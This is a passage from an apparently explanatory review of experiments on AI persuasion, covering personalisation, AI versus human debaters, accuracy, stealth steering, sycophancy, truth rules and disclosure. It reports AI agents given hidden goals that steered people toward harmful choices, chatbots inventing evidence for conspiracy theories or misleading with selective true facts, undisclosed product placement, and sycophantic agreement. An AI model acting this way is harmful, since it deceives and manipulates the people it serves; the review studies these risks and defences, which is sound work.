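| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), United Kingdom | AI with the user's starting opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age and party | AI without this information | 0.4 points more persuasive (0.2 to 0.6) |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | AI with its standard, personalised approach | AI that did not personalise | Gap between the opposing AIs 1.6 points larger (from 2.9 smaller to 6.0 larger) |
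| Argyle and colleagues, United States | AI messages tailored to the individual | Generic AI message | No clear difference |

Much of the apparent conflict in this literature could come from sample size. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and first and last ratings correlate at 0.8, an experiment needs about 22,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 points. Much smaller studies will usually miss an effect of that size. When they do detect it, their estimates will tend to be far too large, because only an overestimate would stand out from the noise.

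Studies also differ on whether personalisation is linked to persuasion. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, personalised replies were associated with more persuasion, according to one referee's summary. When the Polish experiment removed personalisation at random, the loss of persuasion was too small to distinguish from zero. A correlation could appear even if tailoring did nothing, because it is easier to tailor replies to people who explain their concerns, and those people may already be more open to changing their minds.

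The effect of personalisation may also depend on the outcome being measured. In Poland, the AI that supported Rafał Trzaskowski made his supporters more likely to say they would vote, and this effect was 5.2 points weaker without personalisation. This is one result among many comparisons, so it needs replicating, but personalisation could plausibly do more to motivate supporters than to convert opponents.

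In all the conversational experiments, the "non-personalised" AI could still read what the user wrote. If a participant mentioned worrying about rent, the AI could talk about rent. The experiments therefore measured what a profile adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal, which may be why it added so little. The results give reason to doubt demographic microtargeting, but the experiments did not test an assistant that can draw on months of a user's private conversations. Such an assistant might know about the user's debts or recent divorce, and these details would be more useful for exploiting a weakness than age and party.

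### Speed, and the contest with human experts

An AI can write several paragraphs in the time a person takes to begin a sentence. The 2026 contest between AI systems and human persuaders tested whether this speed explains the AI's advantage. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not learn whether their partner was human. The table shows each group's effect on political attitudes compared with a neutral chat.

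| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
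| AI systems | None | About 13 |

The best humans could earn prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No human persuader in the first two of the study's four experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

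In those experiments the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models are bad at keeping to a word limit, so the team reset the target every day with a formula:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

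Here E is the desired average length, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the AI's average length so far. If the AI had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, the target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

The AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI outperforms the debaters mainly because it supplies more information in the time available.

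That is probably most of the explanation, but the experiment changed speed and length together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A 92-second wait could weaken persuasion by giving people time to think of objections. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the results. The reported increase of 54%, or 1.6 claims, implies that coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as a slowed AI that made about 12. On the study's logarithmic scale for claims, that gap is nearly as large as the one between 12 and 37, which accompanied a 4.2-point difference in persuasion. The debaters therefore seem to have been more persuasive per claim than the slowed AI, perhaps because they chose their arguments more carefully.

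Some of the AI's speed advantage also came from the rules. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, which kept them from using AI-generated replies, and they could not type while waiting for an answer. Campaign staff who could paste from a library of good paragraphs would be faster. The conversations were also entirely in writing and between strangers, while many canvassers learned to persuade people in spoken conversation.

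The last experiment in the contest measured donations from a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity, Save the Children, between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. It was prompted to explain what individual donations achieve, so here too it relied on concrete information. Because the experiment did not slow the AI down, it cannot show whether speed mattered as much for donations as for opinions.

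### Persuasiveness and accuracy

An AI that persuades people by supplying information might leave them better informed, but only if the information is true. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate. However, several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

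| Change | Persuasiveness, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not reliable) | +4.9 |
| Llama model told to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not reliable) | −2.5 |

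The information prompt also made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. In one experiment, the figures for GPT-4.5 were 56% and 70%.

The last row of the table suggests that false claims are a by-product of these methods, not the reason they work. Instructing the Llama model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. Across all conditions, among models that made the same total number of claims, those that made more false claims were no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce a long list of facts may run out of good ones and start to make mistakes. In the 2026 contest, too, true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion, so audiences did not penalise the false ones.

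More persuasive AIs tend to be less accurate, but not always. Imitation training improved accuracy with no loss of persuasiveness, and in the 2026 contest some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. Researchers have separately tested whether requiring an AI to tell the truth makes it less persuasive, using AIs that promote conspiracy theories.

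Two professional fact-checkers rated the accuracy of 198 messages, and their ratings agreed well with the automated ones (a correlation of 0.84). But all these messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the automated ratings are right for the models with the worst scores. Accuracy can also differ by side. According to the referees' reports on the voter experiments, the AI arguing for Trump made more false statements than the one arguing for Harris. A commentary quoted by Nature Asia points out that this happened even though the AIs had instructions to be truthful.

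Checking each claim separately also misses what a persuader leaves out. The adviser who shows only Fund C's three best years would get a perfect accuracy score. David Rand, a senior author of both the voter study and the 2025 experiments, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of using every method at once. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations from the 2025 experiments that were predicted to be most persuasive, given the AI model, prompt, training and personalisation. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and moved those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. They contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. Finding the inaccurate claims would require checking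 all of them, which would take far longer than the conversation did.

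## Covert steering and influence in ordinary use

In most of the experiments described so far, people agreed to talk to a chatbot about a subject the researchers had chosen, and the chatbot argued for a position throughout the conversation. Someone who opens an assistant to draft an email hasn't agreed to such a discussion. In ordinary use, a persuasive system can only raise its subject when the conversation turns to it or by introducing it unnoticed, and the user can leave at any time.

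### Eight weeks with a stealth persuader

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, this chatbot argued against the person's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

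Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the groups were equal in size and first and last ratings correlated at 0.8, the smaller estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations. It would then be indistinguishable from zero, and even the top of its range would be less than a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

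Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because the experiments assign people to openly persuasive conversations, whereas chatbots can't force their users into them.

The open conversation came at the end, whereas some of the stealth arguments may have come weeks earlier, and their effect may have partly faded. But fading could explain only part of the tenfold gap, because in the 2025 experiments on British adults, more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

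The average could have arisen in two ways. If a stealth argument worked as well as an open conversation whenever a user encountered one, only 9% of the group would need to have encountered one to produce the overall result (0.034 / 0.36), or 5% based on the yes-or-no question (1 / 21). Alternatively, everyone could have encountered the arguments often and barely changed their views. In the first case, the persuader is as strong as the laboratory results suggest but has few opportunities to persuade. It would have many more as an adviser in a banking app, where customers ask about funds all day.

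Field experiments like this are rare, partly because covert persuasion is hard to study ethically. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics that covert AI agents used in an experiment that researchers ran on the discussion site Reddit and then discontinued. Kalla avoided some of the difficulty by giving participants a chatbot built for the study, but they may have used it differently from their usual assistant.

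### Hidden goals when the choice is already on the table

Hidden goals had much larger effects in the laboratory. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with an AI agent's help. Some participants chose products to buy, and others chose how to handle emotional problems such as a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For emotional problems, the harmful options were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

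The team randomly assigned each person to one of three agents. The neutral agent tried to serve the user's interests. The manipulative agent had hidden objectives that favoured harmful options. The third agent also had hidden objectives, along with a set of established psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and urgency. The table shows how often people changed their preferred option.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
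|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3%, but its table gives 28.3% and 61.4%. Only the table's figures match the reported effect size.

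The psychological tactics did not increase the share of harmful switches, and Akbulut and colleagues later found much the same in their policy experiments. The tactics may even have made the manipulation easier to spot. Among people choosing products, 28.9% of those who used the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who used the agent with only a hidden goal and none of those who used the neutral agent. Sabour and colleagues had not asked about motives, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so. Most participants still described the manipulative agents as helpful.

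These results come from small groups, about 39 people for each combination of agent and type of decision, and participants lost nothing by choosing badly. The 33-point gap in harmful purchases overstates the harm from bad advice, because the neutral agent gave good advice and the gap includes the benefit of that advice. On the other hand, the team screened out people with conditions that might make them vulnerable to distress, and those people might have been easier to steer.

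*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measured the two separately in an experiment that closely resembles the banking example. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so there was no good reason to pick the worse one. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but were significantly less effective.

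### Why the effects differ so much

People's views on economic policy may be more settled than their views on two funds they have never heard of. The election experiments fit this idea. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told the news agency AFP that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). About one in 25 switched in the United States, where most people already had firm views of both candidates.

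But settled views can't explain Kalla's result, because his open conversation moved people by 21 points on the same policy, which is not far from the effect of the fund chatbot. An unfamiliar choice doesn't guarantee a large effect either. The food supplements in the DeepMind study were invented, yet the AI influenced people little more than printed cards did. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the researchers suggested that safety restrictions on health topics had made the model's replies cautious and repetitive.

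Concealment doesn't explain the difference either. The bookshop chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested promoted sponsored titles covertly and still had a large effect.

| Experiment | Did the conversation concern the choice from the start? | Was the aim hidden? | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla, stealth chatbot | No | Yes | 1 |
| Kalla, open conversation | Yes | No | 21 |
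| Salvi and colleagues, persuasive chatbot | Yes | Yes | 41 above chance |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | Yes | Yes | 33 more harmful switches |
| Greubel and colleagues, worse fund | Yes | Not in the version that disclosed a bank's interest | Almost 30 fewer good choices |

The outcomes in the last column are too different to rank closely, but the one tiny effect comes from the only persuader that had to wait for its subject to come up. The most likely explanation is that it had fewer chances to argue and less room to argue each time. A chatbot that answers a question about a payslip can add perhaps two sentences on economic policy before it looks odd, while an open conversation has room for dozens of claims. The operator could have the chatbot raise the subject more often, but users would then be more likely to notice.

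Products come up far more often than policies do. *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, an Inside Retail article by the computer scientists who ran the experiment, shows how easily an assistant can work products into its answers. They asked 179 people to do everyday online tasks with one of three chatbots. One resembled current chatbots, one inserted undisclosed advertisements, and one labelled its sponsored suggestions. Participants didn't know the study was about advertising. If someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, the advertising chatbot would recommend a particular calorie-tracking app.

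The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, yet many participants preferred its answers. Many said that it had influenced their decisions, and some said they had "outsourced" their decision-making to it entirely. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the choices recorded in the bookshop. Still, the experiment suggests that commercial steering can fit into ordinary requests where political steering would seem out of place.

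Freedom to leave probably matters too, though none of these experiments randomly varied it. The average in a paid survey includes people who would otherwise walk away from an open attempt to persuade them. They may also be the hardest to persuade, and if so, the average understates the effect on those who would stay. A customer in a banking app, by contrast, came for advice and still has to choose a fund if she closes the chat.

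### Cost and exposure

The argument that exposure limits AI persuasion predates the field experiment, and Kalla helped make it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which he wrote with Zhongren Chen and others in 2025, takes from political scientist John Zaller the idea that a voter must receive a message before she can accept it. Survey experiments measure acceptance among people who have all received the message, but campaigns spend much of their money getting people to pay attention.

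Chen and Kalla's team first tested acceptance. In an experiment with 5,198 people, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. In a further experiment on three policies, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as the chatbot. The team then estimated what each persuaded voter would cost, which depends on both steps:

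cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one voter / share of those voters who change their minds

A hypothetical campaign that spends $6.50 to bring each voter into a conversation, and changes 13 minds in every 100, pays $6.50 / 0.13 = $50 per voter persuaded. The team estimated $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with traditional methods. By that estimate, chatbots were already cheaper, even though the experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. Later chatbots have been more persuasive than a campaign video on the same immigration question, which would lower the cost further if reaching voters costs the same. The obstacle was volume, because a campaign can easily show an advertisement to millions of people but can't easily get millions to talk to its chatbot.

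Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs AI text conversations for candidates, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that it had sent over 3 million texts in the 2026 American midterm campaign. These led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. If the conversations were as persuasive as those in the 2025 experiment, the firm would have changed about 4,550 minds, or about one for every 660 texts. The true number is probably lower, because voters who reply may stop after a line or two and some of the effect would fade before election day.

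Simon makes the same case more generally. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks getting someone's attention is harder and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. He points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so their effects should be visible by now.

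Reports on the midterms give this some support. The social network analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One expert told CNA that most small operations probably fail to reach an audience. Another warned that some attempts may not have been discovered yet. An election also has no control group, so we can't rule out that the losing side's AI-generated advertisements won it some votes. Those advertisements were mostly images and videos, which reveal little about conversations.

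Some evidence against the sceptics suggests that the laboratory effects go beyond changed survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI raised about three times as much extra money as professional canvassers did. These findings don't answer the point about exposure, because the researchers again assigned people to the conversations.

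The owner of a popular assistant doesn't have to find an audience. Chen and Kalla cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for the main chatbots in March 2025, and expect the risk to grow as more people use them. A shift of 1 percentage point among that many people would change about 1.2 million minds. That would matter in a close election if enough of those people lived in the country holding it, though Kalla's estimate is too imprecise to support this conclusion. The calculation also applies only to someone who controls the assistant, such as its developer or an intruder, because an ordinary campaign still has to send texts to reach people.

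The online discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the further possibility that AI systems could influence a person both directly and through their allies and social media, making AI impossible to avoid. Limited exposure would then no longer limit persuasion. This claim is about future systems, and the field experiment can't test it because its chatbot was only one of many sources in a participant's life.

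For now, the exposure argument is a good reason to doubt that chatbots are secretly changing many votes. It is much weaker for purchases, health and personal decisions, because users raise these subjects with the assistant themselves.

### Influence without a goal

Sycophancy can distort a person's judgement even when nobody wants her to reach a particular conclusion. Suppose the bank customer is 60% sure that Fund C is a good choice, and believes that her adviser gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the adviser agrees with her, she should become about 86% sure:

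odds of 60 to 40 × odds of 80 to 20 = 6 to 1, or about 86%

But a sycophantic adviser would have agreed with her whether the fund was good or bad. Its agreement gives her no evidence about the fund, so she should have stayed at 60%. She reasoned correctly from a wrong belief about the adviser, and every statement in the conversation could be true.

An agent with a hidden goal can use the same kind of warmth. Sabour and colleagues tested an agent with psychological tactics, and it tended to use pleasant ones. In emotional scenarios, 45.8% of its replies tried to make the user feel good, and only 5.1% used guilt. Some of its other replies mainly reassured the user and reinforced what they already thought.

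Users can also influence the model. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) first asked 266 people each for their opinion on one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group then read a fixed statement of the opposing view. The other two groups spent at least ten minutes debating with GPT-4o, which was told to take the opposing side. In one of these groups, the model also had personal details about the participant, such as age, occupation and opinions on related matters. Afterwards, the team asked both the person and the model for a rating on the same scale. The table gives the average size of the change, in points on a five-point scale.

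| Group | Change in people's ratings | Change in the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Debated with a standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated with a personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended closer together mainly because the model had shifted its position, and in 36 mainly because the person had. Exchanges in which participants told personal stories were the most likely to change either side's position. Participants did not find the personalised chatbot noticeably more sycophantic than the standard one.

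Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted, but their measure is poorly suited to detecting persuasion. It records the size of a change but not its direction, so someone who moved away from the chatbot's position counts the same as someone who moved towards it. Even people who only read a statement changed by 0.75 points, and with just over 80 people in each group, the extra change in the debates could easily be due to chance. So could the difference in simple averages between the two chatbots, although they treat personalisation as having amplified the shifts.

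The model's larger movement is clearer, but the experiment's design encouraged it. The team had assigned the model a position opposed to the user's, so it had much more room to move towards the user than away. It may also have returned to the more moderate answers it gives without such instructions. It is also reasonable to concede a good point in a debate about GPS trackers. The model's agreement would be sycophantic only if it depended more on what the user believes than on the reasons she gives, and this experiment did not separate the two.

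If ordinary chatbots do drift towards their users' views, the stealth arguments in Kalla's study may have had even less effect than the measured gap of 0.034 standard deviations. His comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, which may have agreed with people's existing views whenever the policy came up. Part of the gap would then come from removing that agreement.

The same drift could hinder a persuader. An adviser instructed to sell Fund C might give in once the customer explains why she prefers Fund A.

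## Truth rules, disclosure and training: protection without a second system

The company that runs the fund adviser could forbid it to lie, or show customers the instructions it follows. A school or consumer group could teach people how chatbots persuade. None of these measures requires a second AI system or anyone to watch the conversation, so an intermediary is worth using only if it adds protection beyond what they provide.

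### Forbidding the persuader to lie

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. The prompt allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third, where it required accurate and truthful arguments.

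The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100. The last column gives the share of claims that an automated fact-check rated false when the AI argued for a theory.

| AI model | Instruction | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | May invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | May invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
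| Standard GPT-4o | Must be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | May invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

An AI that was free to lie was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version already tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, even though Gemini's claims were false about twice as often.

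Participants showed little sign of noticing the lies. In the first experiment, they rated the AI that promoted the theories and the one that argued against them as about equally unbiased, and they found the promoting AI's arguments stronger. A pooled analysis of the paper's four experiments found slightly better ratings for the AI that argued against the theories, so it isn't clear which AI people prefer.

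The truth rule cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the AI remained about as good at lowering belief. However, the rule was not the only difference between the groups, because the third experiment recruited new participants who were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. Age probably doesn't explain the result, since it would have had to weaken the effect of arguing for the theories while leaving the effect of arguing against them almost unchanged. A bigger problem is that the second experiment's prompt explicitly permitted lying. The drop of about 60% measures the difference between permission and a ban, but many real prompts probably contain neither. An AI whose prompt doesn't mention honesty might lie less to begin with, and the rule would then have a smaller effect.

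The rule worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations, the AI did not really argue for the theory, often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. To produce the overall average, belief in the rest must have risen by about 7.8 points:

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

By this rough arithmetic, weaker arguments account for about 4 of the 7 points that the rule removed, and the AI's failures to argue for the theory account for about 3. Costello and colleagues instead attribute most of the reduction to those failures.

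An operator who wants to mislead people will not add a truth rule, so it matters whether developers can build one into the model. Results for GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, suggest that they can. When instructed to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points. But GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models in the bookshop experiment, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in how strongly those models steered shoppers towards sponsored titles, so a model that won't promote a conspiracy theory may still promote whatever products its operator chooses.

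### Misleading people with true facts

Even under the truth rule, the AI raised belief in the theories it promoted, though an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points respectively, not far below the averages for all such conversations.

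A truth rule has the same gap as claim-by-claim fact-checking, because neither covers what the adviser leaves out. Suppose Fund C gained 14% in each of its three best years and lost 2% in each of the other seven, while Fund A gained 6% every year. The adviser can truthfully say that Fund C beat Fund A by 8 percentage points in each of three years, which it names. Over the whole decade, Fund C's average return was less than half of Fund A's:

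(3 × 14 − 7 × 2) / 10 = 2.8% a year

A stricter rule could forbid misleading overall impressions, but someone would have to decide which omitted facts matter. That decision is fairly easy for three funds with published returns and much harder for a tax policy.

The truth rule probably also worked unusually well in these experiments because most of the evidence contradicts the theories. An AI can find few true claims to support a faked moon landing, but it can find plenty for ordinary political positions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot argued for various British policies, and an automated check rated 95.7% of its 12,681 checkable claims accurate. It still moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no label, and a truth rule would have removed very little of that effect.

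### Correcting people afterwards

After the final questions in each conspiracy experiment, everyone who had talked to an AI assigned to promote a theory read that it might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the persuader's instructions and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. Corrections also reversed the effect in the fourth experiment, even though GPT-4o was much older than the persuading models.

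Costello and colleagues conclude that the corrections more than undid the persuasion, which is true relative to people's starting beliefs. But in the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point. Those who heard the case for it and then the correction ended about 6 points more inclined to believe it than that group. In the second experiment, the gap was about 10 points. Some of the gap may arise because the corrections were meant to rebut particular claims, not argue against the whole theory.

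Conditions for the corrections were also nearly ideal. They came within minutes, reached everyone who needed them, and came from a system that knew the persuader's instructions. An adviser that misleads with true facts would leave few false claims to rebut, and the customer may buy Fund C before anyone corrects her.

The closest evidence on purchases comes from the end of the bookshop experiment. After shoppers had chosen between their book and $1 in cash, they learned which titles had sponsors and chose again. In the groups where the chatbot had used persuasion, the disclosure reduced the share who kept their book by about 5 percentage points. Only 30% to 39% had kept it at first, so this was a net loss of roughly one in seven of them. Salvi and colleagues had picked the sponsored titles at random, so learning about the sponsorship gave shoppers no reason to think the book was bad. A customer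 who learned that Fund C was the worst of the three might react more strongly.

It may be easier to persuade people of a false belief than to get them to spread it. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that some people keep a doubtful new belief to themselves.

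### Telling people what the chatbot is for

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, relies partly on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers of chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI. It doesn't prescribe a design for the notice or require providers to disclose the system's objective.

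*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, tested this approach on 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that presented itself as campaign outreach. One group saw no label. A second saw a card with the EU's badge for AI-generated content, and a banner throughout the chat. The third saw the same card with added text that stated which position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and disclosed that they told it to conceal its aim.

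The chatbot moved the group without a label by 12.6 points, the group with the AI label by 13.1, and the group that also saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions by 6.3. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to the disclosure. A real operator could design the chatbot and the disclosure together.

A small or noisy study might miss a label's effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested whether they could rule out a meaningful one. They had decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically equivalent to none. The estimate was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from about −2 to +2, which is well inside that range. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But it gave them little new information, since 98% of the group without a label also knew that they had talked to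 an AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the effect of the fuller disclosure through persuasion knowledge, the idea that people judge a message more critically once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. Participants who saw the instructions were more aware of the attempt and reported arguing back more in their heads. In the chat, 15.5% of them used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. They also wrote slightly more messages, so they didn't resist just by leaving early. However, the team measured awareness and counterarguing after the change of attitude, so it is uncertain which came first.

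Not everyone took in the disclosure. Of those who saw it, 79.1% remembered it afterwards, while 1.4% of the group with only the AI label wrongly remembered seeing such a notice. If the disclosure affected only people who remembered it, its effect on them was larger than the average of 6.66 points in this analysis:

6.66 / (0.791 − 0.014) ≈ 8.6 points

The assumption is debatable, because people can become more careful after seeing a notice and then forget it. The notice may also have less effect as they get used to it.

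Since the chatbot's claims were almost all accurate, the disclosure also made people less responsive to true information. That could be reasonable, because a campaign's chatbot presents only one side. But the experiment can't show whether people discounted the weak arguments more than the strong ones.

A disclosure of purpose also relies on an honest deployer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the real instructions because they ran the chatbot themselves. A company would have to report its own, and might be reluctant to, because participants who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, like those under the EU's rules on political advertising. These rules require advertisements to name their sponsors and, if they are targeted using personal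 data, to explain the main targeting criteria. Even an honest report of the instructions would not reveal a preference for Fund C that came from training.

Disclosure achieved much less in the bookshop. Salvi and colleagues told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each promoted title "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the labels. Based on the reported standard errors, the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 percentage points to an increase of 1. Even a 12-point reduction would remove only about 30% of the effect above chance.

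The two notices gave people different information. Shoppers learned which books had sponsors, but they didn't see an instruction telling the chatbot to change their minds. Salvi and colleagues suggest that many did not connect the labels with bias in the chatbot's advice. Shoppers also had less reason to resist, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse on average than the others. Telling the customer in the banking app that "the company earns a fee on Fund C" might not be enough. A notice saying "this adviser has instructions to sell you Fund C" would be closer to the disclosure that worked.

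### Teaching people to expect persuasion

Anyone can give a general warning, so it doesn't depend on the deployer's honesty. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a short text that some participants read before talking to a chatbot. It warned that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may present information selectively, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

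The first experiment involved 1,992 Americans and conversations about housing policy. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale that combined four attitudes with a choice between two charities. In the second experiment, with 1,216 people and 15 political topics, it reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, though the 95% interval just included zero. Orchinik and Rand combined the results as percentages and found that the warning reduced persuasion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). The paper, from September 2026, had not yet gone through peer review.

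Their estimate that the warning halved persuasion is less certain than the interval suggests. When they combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The percentage calculation probably gives more weight to topics on which the unwarned group happened to move a long way, and on those topics the warning will also seem to have prevented more. On the other hand, the chatbot usually argued against people's starting views, so some of the 8.4 points may be regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent. If so, the warning reduced real persuasion by more than a quarter.

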